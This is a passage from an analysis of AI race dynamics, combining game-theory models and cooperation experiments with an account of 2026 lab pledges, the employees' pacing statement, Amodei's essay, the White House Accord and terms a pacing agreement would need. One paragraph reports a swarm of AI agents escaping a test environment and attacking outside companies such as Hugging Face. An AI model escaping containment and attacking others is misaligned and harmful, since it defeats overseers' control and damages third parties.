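The possibility that any round could be the last reduces *w*. If each year has an even chance of being the last, *w* cannot be above 0.5, however patient the rivals are. If everyone knows the date of the last round, both rivals should in theory cheat in every round. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so both will cheat then. Since that will happen anyway, neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

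Cheating can also end the contest. Suppose a rival that cheats has a probability *q* of winning permanently, after which it collects 100 a year and spends nothing. If it fails, both rivals spend 25 from then on. Keeping the deal is then at least as good as cheating only if *w*(21.4 − 75*q*) is at least 6.4. When *q* is 10 percent, *w* must be at least 0.46. When *q* is 20 percent, *w* must be 1, so any impatient rival will cheat. Discovering a successful breach afterwards doesn't help, because the victim can no longer punish it.

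### More rivals, unequal rivals and outsiders

If none of three equal rivals holds back, each spends 22.2 and nets 11.1. If each cuts its spending by 60 percent, as the two rivals did, each nets 24.4. A rival that cheats nets 33.3, because it takes winnings from two others instead of one. The minimum weight rises from 0.30 with two rivals to 0.40 with three and 0.48 with five.

In Gan's model of competing AI labs, each lab puts 11 percent of its compute into making models more capable when there are two labs, 50 percent when there are three, and 95 percent, the most the model allows, when there are four. Those figures assume that the total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab adds its own danger, the labs may each slow down somewhat, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates.

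When rivals are unequal, the weaker one has more reason to break the deal. Suppose one of two rivals gets twice as much out of each unit it spends. If both again cut their spending by 60 percent, the stronger one keeps the deal when *w* is at least 0.20, but the weaker one keeps it only when *w* is at least 0.40. The weaker rival gains more from breaking the deal by surprise and loses less if open competition returns.

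This fits *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), in which pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which repeats the game with language models as players, gives the rules. Unsafe development paid more in every round, whatever the other player did, but each unsafe choice raised a player's own risk of losing everything at the end. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of stopping each time. Fernández Domingos and Han found that early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind explained unsafe choices. Neither the level of danger nor people's general attitude to risk had the effect they had predicted.

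An outsider can do more damage to a deal than an extra member. Suppose two rivals hold their spending to 10 and a newcomer stays out of the deal. The newcomer does best by spending about 25, which wins it 55 percent of the prize. Each member nets 12.4, barely more than the 11.1 it would get if all three spent freely. Because the members would lose so little if the deal collapsed, each will keep it only if *w* is at least 0.78.

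### Models in which each lab chooses once

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out an early formal model of an AI race. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level determines the chance of avoiding disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model treats a disaster as equally bad for every team, since it leaves them all with nothing.

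Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, and each is as willing to risk disaster as to lose. If the weaker team takes no precautions, its score is 0.5. The stronger team can then win only if its safety level is below 0.1, which makes disaster more than 90 percent likely.

*Racing to the precipice* finds that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger. More surprisingly, so can information, because a team that knows exactly how close its rival is also knows how much safety it has to give up. This result depends on each team choosing its safety level only once, so information can make the race tighter but can't reveal a breach in time for anyone to respond.

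The labs in Gan's model also make a single choice, the share of compute they will devote to capability research throughout a period of rapid progress. In the main scenario, three competing labs finish this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe.

Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to go at the slower pace would fail, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. This follows from the set-up, in which no lab can threaten to respond. The size of the gap also depends on how much a head start is worth. Gan sets this value so that the labs choose to use half their compute for research. At that value, a lab one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55 percent of the time. If the contest were half as decisive, the labs would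 use 8 percent of their compute for research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 percent.

Gan's model also includes a case in which a lab gains nothing by cheating. If every lab published its capability findings at once, extra research by one lab would advance them all equally. The labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule without enforcement. In practice, labs publish with delays and could withhold their best findings.

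### Models in which rivals can respond

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other, but a firm that stops can never start again. Developing the technology risks a disaster that would wipe out both firms' profits. Once the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other does, but not otherwise.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and prefer to stop too. The argument also works for more than two firms, so having more rivals does not necessarily prevent a deal.

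If each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. They may also do so if each suspects that the other would never stop, and when that suspicion is strong enough, this is the only stable outcome. At moderate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can even make things worse, because each firm has less to lose by waiting for the other to stop first, so neither wants to go first. Very fast detection removes the problem. These results depend on stopping being permanent, because a firm that has stopped cannot then punish a rival that carries on.

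*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, allows firms to slow down and speed up at will while safety research advances at a steady rate. Suppose safety advances at half the speed of a racing firm, and the risk is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. With the earlier illustrative values of α = 0.3 for a firm's own progress and β = 0.2 for its rival's, a deal to keep pace with safety becomes stable once the risk reaches about 5 percent per period, and racing stops being stable above 15 percent.

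Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay. With a discount rate of 15 percent and a disaster risk of 10 percent per period, their formula implies that a deal holds for delays of up to about 5.8 periods. If the risk is 6 percent, it holds only for delays of up to one period. A deal is easier to keep when the race is more dangerous, because a firm that cheats has more to fear from the race it would start. They suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting in an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with nearly the same access as an employee.

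This model also shows why a leader may refuse to wait. In one example, if the rival never slows down, a leader that paces itself until the rival catches up earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would earn if it kept racing.

### When winning is itself dangerous

Suppose any spending of 25 in the original contest carries a 30 percent chance of a disaster that leaves both rivals with nothing. Multiplying the payoffs by the 70 percent chance of survival gives a different game:

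| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A nets 40, B nets 40 | A nets 13, B nets 32.5 |
| **A races** | A nets 32.5, B nets 13 | A nets 17.5, B nets 17.5 |

Even in a single round, a rival now does better by holding back if it expects the other to do the same. The prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance problem, like that of the townspeople who would all build the dike if they could count on their neighbours. Each rival should hold back if it thinks the other is at least 38 percent likely to do so. Any risk above about 14 percent removes the temptation to race alone.

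*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a similar case about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. It argues that people who favour racing, who usually treat it as the best choice whatever the other side does, overestimate the benefits of winning and forget that racing makes the other side more likely to race.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes instead that the rivals in its model race however bad the catastrophe would be. The winner gets a large advantage, and a catastrophe hits everyone, so a rival that holds back while the other goes ahead loses the advantage and is still exposed to the catastrophe.

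These papers differ partly over whether one side's restraint makes the world safer. In the table, two racers are no more dangerous than one, so a rival that expects the other to race has no safety reason to hold back. If each racer instead added its own 30 percent risk, two racers would survive only 49 percent of the time, and each would net about 12.3. Holding back would then be better whatever the other did, since it nets 13 even against a racer.

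### What people do in experiments

Dal Bó and Fréchette combined data from 15 papers on repeated prisoner's dilemmas, covering 2,415 people and more than 157,000 choices. After each round, the game continued with a fixed probability that the players knew. The table gives their estimates of how many people cooperate in the first round when the payoffs are similar to those in the contest.

| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
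|---|---|---|---|
| **10.5%** | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| **50%** | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| **89.5%** | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Experienced players respond strongly to the chance of another round, as the theory predicts, but beginners hardly respond at all. AI developers may not get to practice, so they could respond like beginners.

Cooperation isn't guaranteed even when a grim trigger could sustain it. By the fifteenth game, 53 percent of people cooperated in the opening round when it could, compared with 17 percent when it could not. In games that also passed the stricter test that allows for doubts about the other player, 63 percent cooperated.

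*A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012) varied how quickly people could respond to each other. Pairs played for 60 seconds. The median rate of mutual cooperation was 89 percent when players could change their choice at any moment, 25 percent when they could change it only once in each of eight equal intervals, and zero when they made a single choice for the whole minute.

The payoffs mattered much more when responses were slow. With instant responses, the median was 93 percent in the version closest to the contest and 81 percent in the version with the greatest temptation and the mildest punishment. With eight intervals, the medians were 75 percent and zero, respectively.

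Everyone knew when the minute would end. The theory of unravelling predicts no cooperation in that case, but the typical pair with instant responses cooperated until the last few seconds. A known end still reduces cooperation somewhat. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó found more cooperation in games that could stop at any time than in games of the same expected length with a fixed end.

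Dal Bó and Fréchette also describe experiments in which each player saw an unreliable private signal of what the other had done. In Matsushima and Toyama's experiment, 78 percent of people cooperated in the first round when the signal was right 90 percent of the time. When it was right 60 percent of the time, 44 percent did, about as many as one would expect if the players were never going to meet again. In an experiment by Aoyagi and colleagues, private signals that were 90 percent accurate reduced first-round cooperation only from 65 to 61 percent. Many players waited for two or three bad signals before they retaliated.

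A small study by Feinberg and Snyder found a larger effect. The experimenters sometimes replaced a player's payoff with the payoff for being cheated. People cooperated 68 percent of the time when the experimenters revealed afterwards which payoffs they had changed, and 21 percent of the time when they didn't. Only 16 people took part, so the exact numbers mean little, but the difference is what one would expect if players cooperate less when they can't tell cheating from bad luck.

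### Is cooperation easier than the models imply?

Rivals can deter cheating without threatening endless retaliation. If both spend 25 for one year after a breach and then go back to 10, the cheat gains 6.4 and loses 15 a year later, which is a net loss if *w* is at least 0.43. A short punishment also does less damage if it turns out to be a mistake. People seem to be good at restoring cooperation after a breach. When someone in Friedman and Oprea's experiment stopped cooperating before the last ten seconds, the pair eventually resumed cooperation in 85 percent of cases.

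Rivals may also keep their word to protect their other dealings with each other. British whips who broke a pair risked the rest of their dealings with the other side, and labs that relied on each other for security warnings or safety research would run a similar risk.

These arguments are strongest when each round starts afresh. But in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that races in secret keeps its lead after the others respond, so a year of punishment would not remove it. The players in the experiments also risked only a few cents and could see exactly what each choice would earn them.

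AI companies disagree about what each choice would earn them because they disagree about the danger. If A thinks racing carries a 30 percent chance of disaster and B thinks it carries 5 percent, B expects to net 44.1 by racing alone and 40 by holding back. A wants to hold back only if B does, but B still faces a prisoner's dilemma and will keep the deal only if it expects retaliation for breaking it.

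*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Suppose A and B agree that the risk is 30 percent, but each thinks being left behind would be as bad as the disaster. The 13 in the table then becomes zero, and each should hold back only if it is at least 70 percent sure the other will.

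## What have AI developers offered one another?

A company that needs to be 70 percent sure of its rivals' restraint has little evidence beyond their public statements. In 2026 the heads of several frontier developers said they wanted AI to advance more slowly, and some suggested they would slow down if others did. Rivals can rely on a conditional pledge only if they know what the company will do, what they must do first, and who will check. Most of the offers left out at least one of these details.

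### Early promises to stop

OpenAI made one of the first offers in its 2018 charter. It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI suggested that a better-than-even chance of success within two years might trigger the promise. But it would judge for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious and how close that rival was, and it does not appear to have applied the clause to anyone.

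Later promises depended on how dangerous a company's own models were rather than on what its rivals did. Anthropic said in its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 that it would pause the training of more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. A company that kept such a promise might have to stop while its rivals carried on, which is the worst outcome for a player in the prisoner's dilemma.

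The companies later loosened their commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This reverses a conditional pledge, because one careless company could release the others from their promises. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and dropped its promise to pause on its own. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. *Time* magazine reported that Anthropic now promised to delay development only if its leaders thought it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant.

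Seven outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger controls on AI, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Several of the reviewers already shared the institute's worries about advanced AI, but anyone can check their conclusion by comparing the companies' old and new policies. Rivals therefore have good reason to doubt any promise that a company can revise by itself.

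### Slowing down if everyone else does

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every other company and country would pause too. He said he thought so. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a panel there that he would also like more time, but that an enforceable agreement with geopolitical adversaries would be very hard to get. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he said, the contest would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work something out.

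Hassabis was answering a hypothetical question, and his condition required every company and country to agree, which gave each of them a veto. Amodei's condition was narrower, but neither he nor Hassabis could meet it, because the American government decides which chips may go to China.

Anthropic made a more deliberate statement on 4 June in *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark (SiliconANGLE, 2026). They warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors. As evidence that work was speeding up, Anthropic reported that its staff were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" (quoted in Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, 2026). They expected that Anthropic would slow or pause if other leading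 developers verifiably did so.

This came closer to a conditional pledge than anything a frontier developer had offered before, but "expecting" to do something is weaker than promising it. The condition also depended on verifying what other developers were doing, and no system for that existed. Anthropic firmly promised only research. An extract in Genetic Literacy Project's *Recursive self-improvement* (2026) commits the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm on AI's effects on society, to help build the systems that "a credible slowdown or pause would require".

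Some readers read the essay as a stronger offer than it was. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) described it as a call for the major laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) more accurately said that Anthropic had "raised the possibility" of a coordinated, verified pause. A rival that relied on the stronger reading could have waited for Anthropic to go first while Anthropic waited for the others.

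### The employees' statement

On 28 July employees of the leading developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast the most advanced AI improves, without stopping it. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compared pacing with a pause in a comment that the blogger thezvi quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Eth wrote that a pause is like stepping on a car's brakes, whereas pacing is like declining to attach a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, at least if nobody could turn the engine off.

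The signers warned that AI might soon improve faster than people could understand or control it, and that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. Their only request was for the US government to support an international project to build the technical tools and institutions "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The signers neither promised to slow down nor asked their employers to. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed but added that he would like the labs to start designing such mechanisms themselves before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, commented in a later version of *Pacing the Frontier* that pacing would work only if it was international, and that a badly designed scheme could make things worse.

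Signatures rose from 1,171 in an early version to 1,386 in a later one. The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes a count of 546 signers at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google and its AI lab, DeepMind. That was 9.8, 3.3 and 1.9 percent of the people who listed those employers on LinkedIn. The share among researchers was probably higher, since the LinkedIn totals presumably include sales and office staff.

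These numbers give some idea of how one proposal's draft pledge for AI researchers to stop work might fare. If the statement had needed 200 signers at every lab, Google would have been one short, even though signers gave up very little by signing. thezvi noticed that one major developer, Elon Musk's xAI (by then part of SpaceX), was conspicuously missing.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. According to Axios, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording and he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development with White House officials. But in its endorsement, OpenAI placed that need "at some point in the future", when AI might be accelerating so fast that the world would have to pace it. OpenAI did not say how fast that would be or who would decide when that point had come. Anthropic said its own research showed the need for tools to pace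 frontier AI development.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, called the statement decent but said it was "softpedaling". He objected to phrases such as "may need the option to buy time". thezvi defended the vagueness because it let people sign even if they disagreed about the danger or about whether it was time to act. The vagueness probably brought in more signatures, but it meant that a signature showed little about what would persuade the signer to slow down.

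### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Six weeks later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that the time had come. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Two things had changed his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also escaped a test environment and attacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make their models safer.

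Amodei's plan starts with evaluators embedded in each frontier developer to check that it keeps its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Democratic governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, regardless of what its rivals did, and called on governments to require the same of other companies. The evaluators would not slow Anthropic down, though they might help rivals believe a later promise to slow. The limits on progress would affect speed directly, but they depended on other companies and partly on government support. Amodei's outline of the plan gives no figure for the new pace and no start date.

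Depending on governments could mean a long wait, by Amodei's own account. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who takes a full day to say hello.

His rivals replied within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, recounts:

| Eastern time, 12 September | Who replied | What they wrote |
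|---|---|---|
| **About 11 am** | Elon Musk, head of SpaceX | "Dario is right" |
| **12.30 pm** | Sam Altman, OpenAI | He agreed on the "need to pace the frontier" |
| **7 pm** | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction was correct, but "the details need working through" |

Altman was the only one of the three to follow up with something specific. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he called outside evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He also said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before addressing AI safety. He did not say OpenAI would train its models more slowly.

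If each of the four men had meant "I will slow down if the other three do", all their conditions would have been met by that evening, and all four companies should have started to slow down. But they had not agreed how much to slow or when to start, so each could carry on without breaking its word. Hassabis had also said in January that he would want every country to join, and China had not. The leaders' public agreement therefore gave none of them an immediate reason to act.

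### Doubts about the companies' motives

Many people suspected that the companies had something to gain. Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing at a valuation near $1 trillion a few days before its June essay, and Fudan University pointed out the timing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) similarly notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing its listing when it proposed in the September essay that everyone slow down. Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

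If every company slowed by the same proportion, the leader would keep its advantage while spending less, as in the earlier contest. But successful arrangements also benefit their parties. MPs pair because they want to be somewhere else, and nobody thinks less of the arrangement for it. A selfish motive becomes a problem when the company's interests change, for example if a rival overtakes it or investors want faster growth.

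It is also hard to tell whether the companies mean their warnings. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company that only wanted to raise its share price might have left that out, but listing every conceivable risk helps protect a company if investors later sue.

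Altman made a more definite concession when he said OpenAI would delay its own listing because it had too much safety work to do. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so the delay did not leave it short of money to compete.

The companies may also have wanted to prevent harsher rules. Congressional elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were demanding action on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a forced pause. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first might have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown.

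On the night Amodei's essay appeared, David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that protect the companies already in front.

### Would slowing down alone achieve anything?

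The companies reply to Sacks that a developer that slows down alone only changes who leads. Anthropic had given this reason for dropping its promise to pause, and the employees gave a version of it in July. It is a fair answer to the charge of hypocrisy, because someone who would pay a tax if everyone paid it is not a hypocrite for declining to pay it alone.

But the argument is weaker for a company that is well ahead. Amodei recognises this when he writes that American developers can slow down by as much as their lead over Chinese projects without being overtaken. The same reasoning applies between American companies. If Anthropic were four months ahead of OpenAI, it could delay its next model by up to four months without falling behind. In Fudenberg and Koh's example of a leader that waits for its rival to catch up, the leader earns only about 1.5 percent less than it would have by racing.

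Anthropic could object that it might be less than four months ahead, that nobody can measure a lead precisely, and that it would do better to save the time for a more dangerous stage. Those are reasons for a delay that is shorter than the full lead, or that comes later, but they don't show that a delay would achieve nothing. Amodei plainly thinks the risk is significant, so if Anthropic's leaders agree with Karpf that the company is winning, the promise *Time* reported in February may already apply, though only Anthropic can decide whether it does.

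In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed that the lab with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier AI research, but should let everyone else use it. Howard argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing. However, a rival could use the top model to build a better one, which would move the frontier and make the rival the new leader. The rule would slow whoever was in front and help everyone else catch up, so it would narrow the gap between labs more than it slowed the race. Howard does not want self-improving AI to slow down. He was arguing that Anthropic's behaviour did not match its warnings.

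Sacks and the companies that replied to his dare both overlook a third option besides slowing down alone or waiting for the government. A company could publish an offer to hold back by a stated amount from a stated date if named rivals did the same. If the rivals refused, it would lose only some secrecy about its plans. Competition law might be an obstacle, but Sacks's challenge would be much harder to dismiss if a company had made such an offer and its rivals had turned it down.

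### The White House Accord

On 29 September, the companies signed their next joint document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it with Trump, and Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. Trump called it "morally binding", meaning that no court can enforce it.

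The one-page text commits each company to four layers of checks, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length. A company must monitor what its models can do and how they behave, both during training and after release, and make sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team must confirm that this monitoring works. The company must also "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" and have a committee of independent board members oversee all of this.

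The companies had asked for a slower race. The agreement they signed adds supervision, but none of its layers limits how fast a company can improve its models. A company that found a serious problem would have to fix it, which might delay a release, but it could meet every requirement and still train its next model as quickly as its chips allowed. The signers also all accepted the same duties, and no company's duties depended on what the others did.

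Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and treated the matter as settled. Basu summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", though the accord also refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Work on the accord since then has been about auditing. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies had until 31 December to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors.

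### Has any company slowed down?

OpenAI is the clearest case of a company that paused work. Altman said, according to Axios, that the attack on Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause its model training. But OpenAI paused because of its own security failure and asked nothing of its rivals in return. Such a pause can also be partial. When OpenAI tightened its security in August, other models took up most of the compute this freed.

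No frontier developer appears to have announced since September that it is slowing model development, either alone or to match a rival. OpenAI launched a range of products, including a more independent personal assistant, on the day Brockman signed the accord. Anthropic released two new models in November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was out the same month. The best models scored under 1 percent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 when it appeared in March, and Fable 5.2 has since scored 79 percent.

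These releases do not prove that the companies have ignored their own advice. A model released in November may have finished most of its training before Amodei published his essay. He also wrote that pacing would not mean halting training, and that progress would "still seem fast". Anthropic may have held back and released a weaker model in November than it could have.

But this means outsiders cannot tell whether a company is pacing itself, because they do not know how fast it would otherwise have gone. A company could exaggerate its restraint by claiming to have planned a quicker release. Rivals who see new models arriving every few months cannot distinguish restraint from racing, so they have little reason to hold back in return.

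The companies have matched each other in working with independent evaluators, which does not affect their speed. In October 2026, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, now had employee-like access. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in mid-November, two months after Altman promised to follow.

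## What would an agreement between AI companies have to specify?

The heads of four AI companies endorsed a slower pace in September 2026 without agreeing on terms. In November, Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, could still complain that "no one knows what that means". Anthropic had named some of the missing terms in its June essay. In a passage that Felstead quotes, it said a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". The companies would also have to agree on the size of the cuts, how to respond to cheating and how to leave. An imaginary agreement might look like this:

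| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| **What is limited** | Compute used for research to make models more capable |
| **Baseline** | Each lab's average use in the six months before talks began |
| **Ratio of cuts** | Every lab cuts by the same percentage |
| **Trigger** | A fixed date, or a failed safety test at any lab |
| **Condition for resuming** | The model passes a harder test |
| **Adjudicator** | An auditor that all the labs have hired |
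| **Response to a breach** | The other labs may undo their latest cut |
| **Right to leave** | Three months' notice |

### What the labs would limit

Labs would struggle to cut their total compute because they have already promised to pay for so much of it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic signed compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them lasting years. Most proposals therefore would restrict what labs do with their chips.

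A cap on the compute used to train each model would be simple, but *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that it would not stop progress, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given result every year, a lab that cut its training compute by a third would be back where it started in about seven months.

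Limits on releases would be the easiest to check, since customers notice a new model. But a lab could finish a model, keep it in-house and use it to build the next one, so research would continue while customers went without it.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, a research group, suggest capping the share of compute that a company uses for capability research. Their example is a company that cuts this share from 64 to 19 percent and raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 percent. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (runaway improvement by AI that does AI research) by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent disaster, and would use it to set up something more durable. Under a percentage cap, however, a lab that doubled its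 total compute could also double its research.

Labs could instead limit the AI they use for AI research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes two ways to do this. Under a six-month lag, for example, labs could use only models no more capable than those they had trained six months earlier. Under a freeze, they could not use any model above a fixed level of capability. The comparison slightly favours compute caps, which slow research immediately, but adding a lag or freeze would also bring longer-term benefits.

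Willison quotes Jeremy Howard's suggestion that the leading lab should not use its top model for frontier research. This is similar to a freeze that binds only the lab in first place. Howard argued that letting everyone else use the model would also avoid a dangerous imbalance of power. But a lab could escape the rule by hiding its best model so that a rival appeared to be ahead. A freeze on every lab would remove that incentive, though the labs would still have to find out about secret models.

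### The baseline and the ratio

Sam Altman has said that AI progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be", according to the Associated Press's *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Under that standard, a company could inflate its baseline by overstating how fast it would otherwise have moved. Measuring cuts from past use would limit this problem, especially if the baseline period ended before anyone expected a deal.

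The labs would still have to specify how they would treat planned growth. If a lab had planned to double its compute over the next year but held it at today's level instead, it would have half of what it had planned without having switched off any chips. One lab might count that as a 50 percent cut and another as no cut.

Capping capability research at a fixed share of each lab's compute needs no baseline, but it cuts some labs' research more than others'. Suppose two labs have 100 units of compute each, and one uses 64 for capability research while the other uses 30. Under a 15 percent cap, both would be limited to 15 units, so the first would give up 49 units and a lead of more than two to one, while the second would give up only 15.

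Legislators can pair one for one because the difference between two totals decides a vote. Labs are competing to reach the next level of capability first, and the time each needs depends on how much compute it can use. Suppose the next generation of models requires 96 units of research compute. Lab A can use 12 units a month, Lab B can use 8, and Lab C, which stays outside the agreement, can use 6.

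| | No cuts | A and B each cut 4 units | A and B each cut a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lab A** | 12 units, 8 months | 8 units, 12 months | 8 units, 12 months |
| **Lab B** | 8 units, 12 months | 4 units, 24 months | 5.3 units, 18 months |
| **Lab C (outside)** | 6 units, 16 months | 6 units, 16 months | 6 units, 16 months |

Suppose A has 12 units and B has 8. If each cuts 4 units, A goes from having 1.5 times as many as B to having twice as many, and it finishes a year ahead of B instead of four months ahead. If each cuts a third, A still has 1.5 times as many.

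Even then, B finishes six months behind A, because both now take 50 percent longer. B might reasonably care more about the gap in months than about the ratio. To keep the gap at four months, A would have to cut by 43 percent while B cut by 33 percent. A might agree if it were worried enough about the danger, but it would give up more than B.

### The competitor outside the agreement

C has not changed its plans, but it moves from third place to second. A still finishes four months ahead of its nearest rival, so C's absence from the agreement hurts B more than A. B could insist that neither signer cut by more than a quarter until C joins, since with a cut of a quarter B would finish at the same time as C. If C joined and also cut by a third, it would take 24 months and return to third place.

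C might not do as well as the table suggests, because trailing labs also learn from leading ones. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American labs would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to copy and worse algorithms to steal. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds that as a follower catches up, it has less to learn from the leader, so a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than its lead suggests. This helps A more than B, since C could still overtake B by copying A.

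An outsider may also object to rules that its larger rivals wrote. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, complained that under Amodei's September plan "a handful of the most powerful labs based in one country" would set the limits, according to the Associated Press. C would have more reason to join if it had helped choose the baseline.

### What starts a pause and what ends it

The cuts could begin on a fixed date or when something alarming happens. Anthropic's safety policy already contains a fairly precise trigger. It defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, plausibly because AI has automated research. In November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. That week, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research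 right now* that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already, based on an investigation by METR, where Cotra works.

Even a numerical trigger leaves room for argument, and labs may not choose the same number. AFP's *OpenAI and Anthropic unveil AI speedometers but no brakes* (2026) reports that the two companies have begun to publish data on their speed but disagree about which unit to measure it in and at what threshold to slow down.

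In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a different trigger, a failed test for dangerous capabilities such as finding software vulnerabilities or developing biological weapons. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it. The developer also pauses similar models and does not publish related research.
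3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar models.
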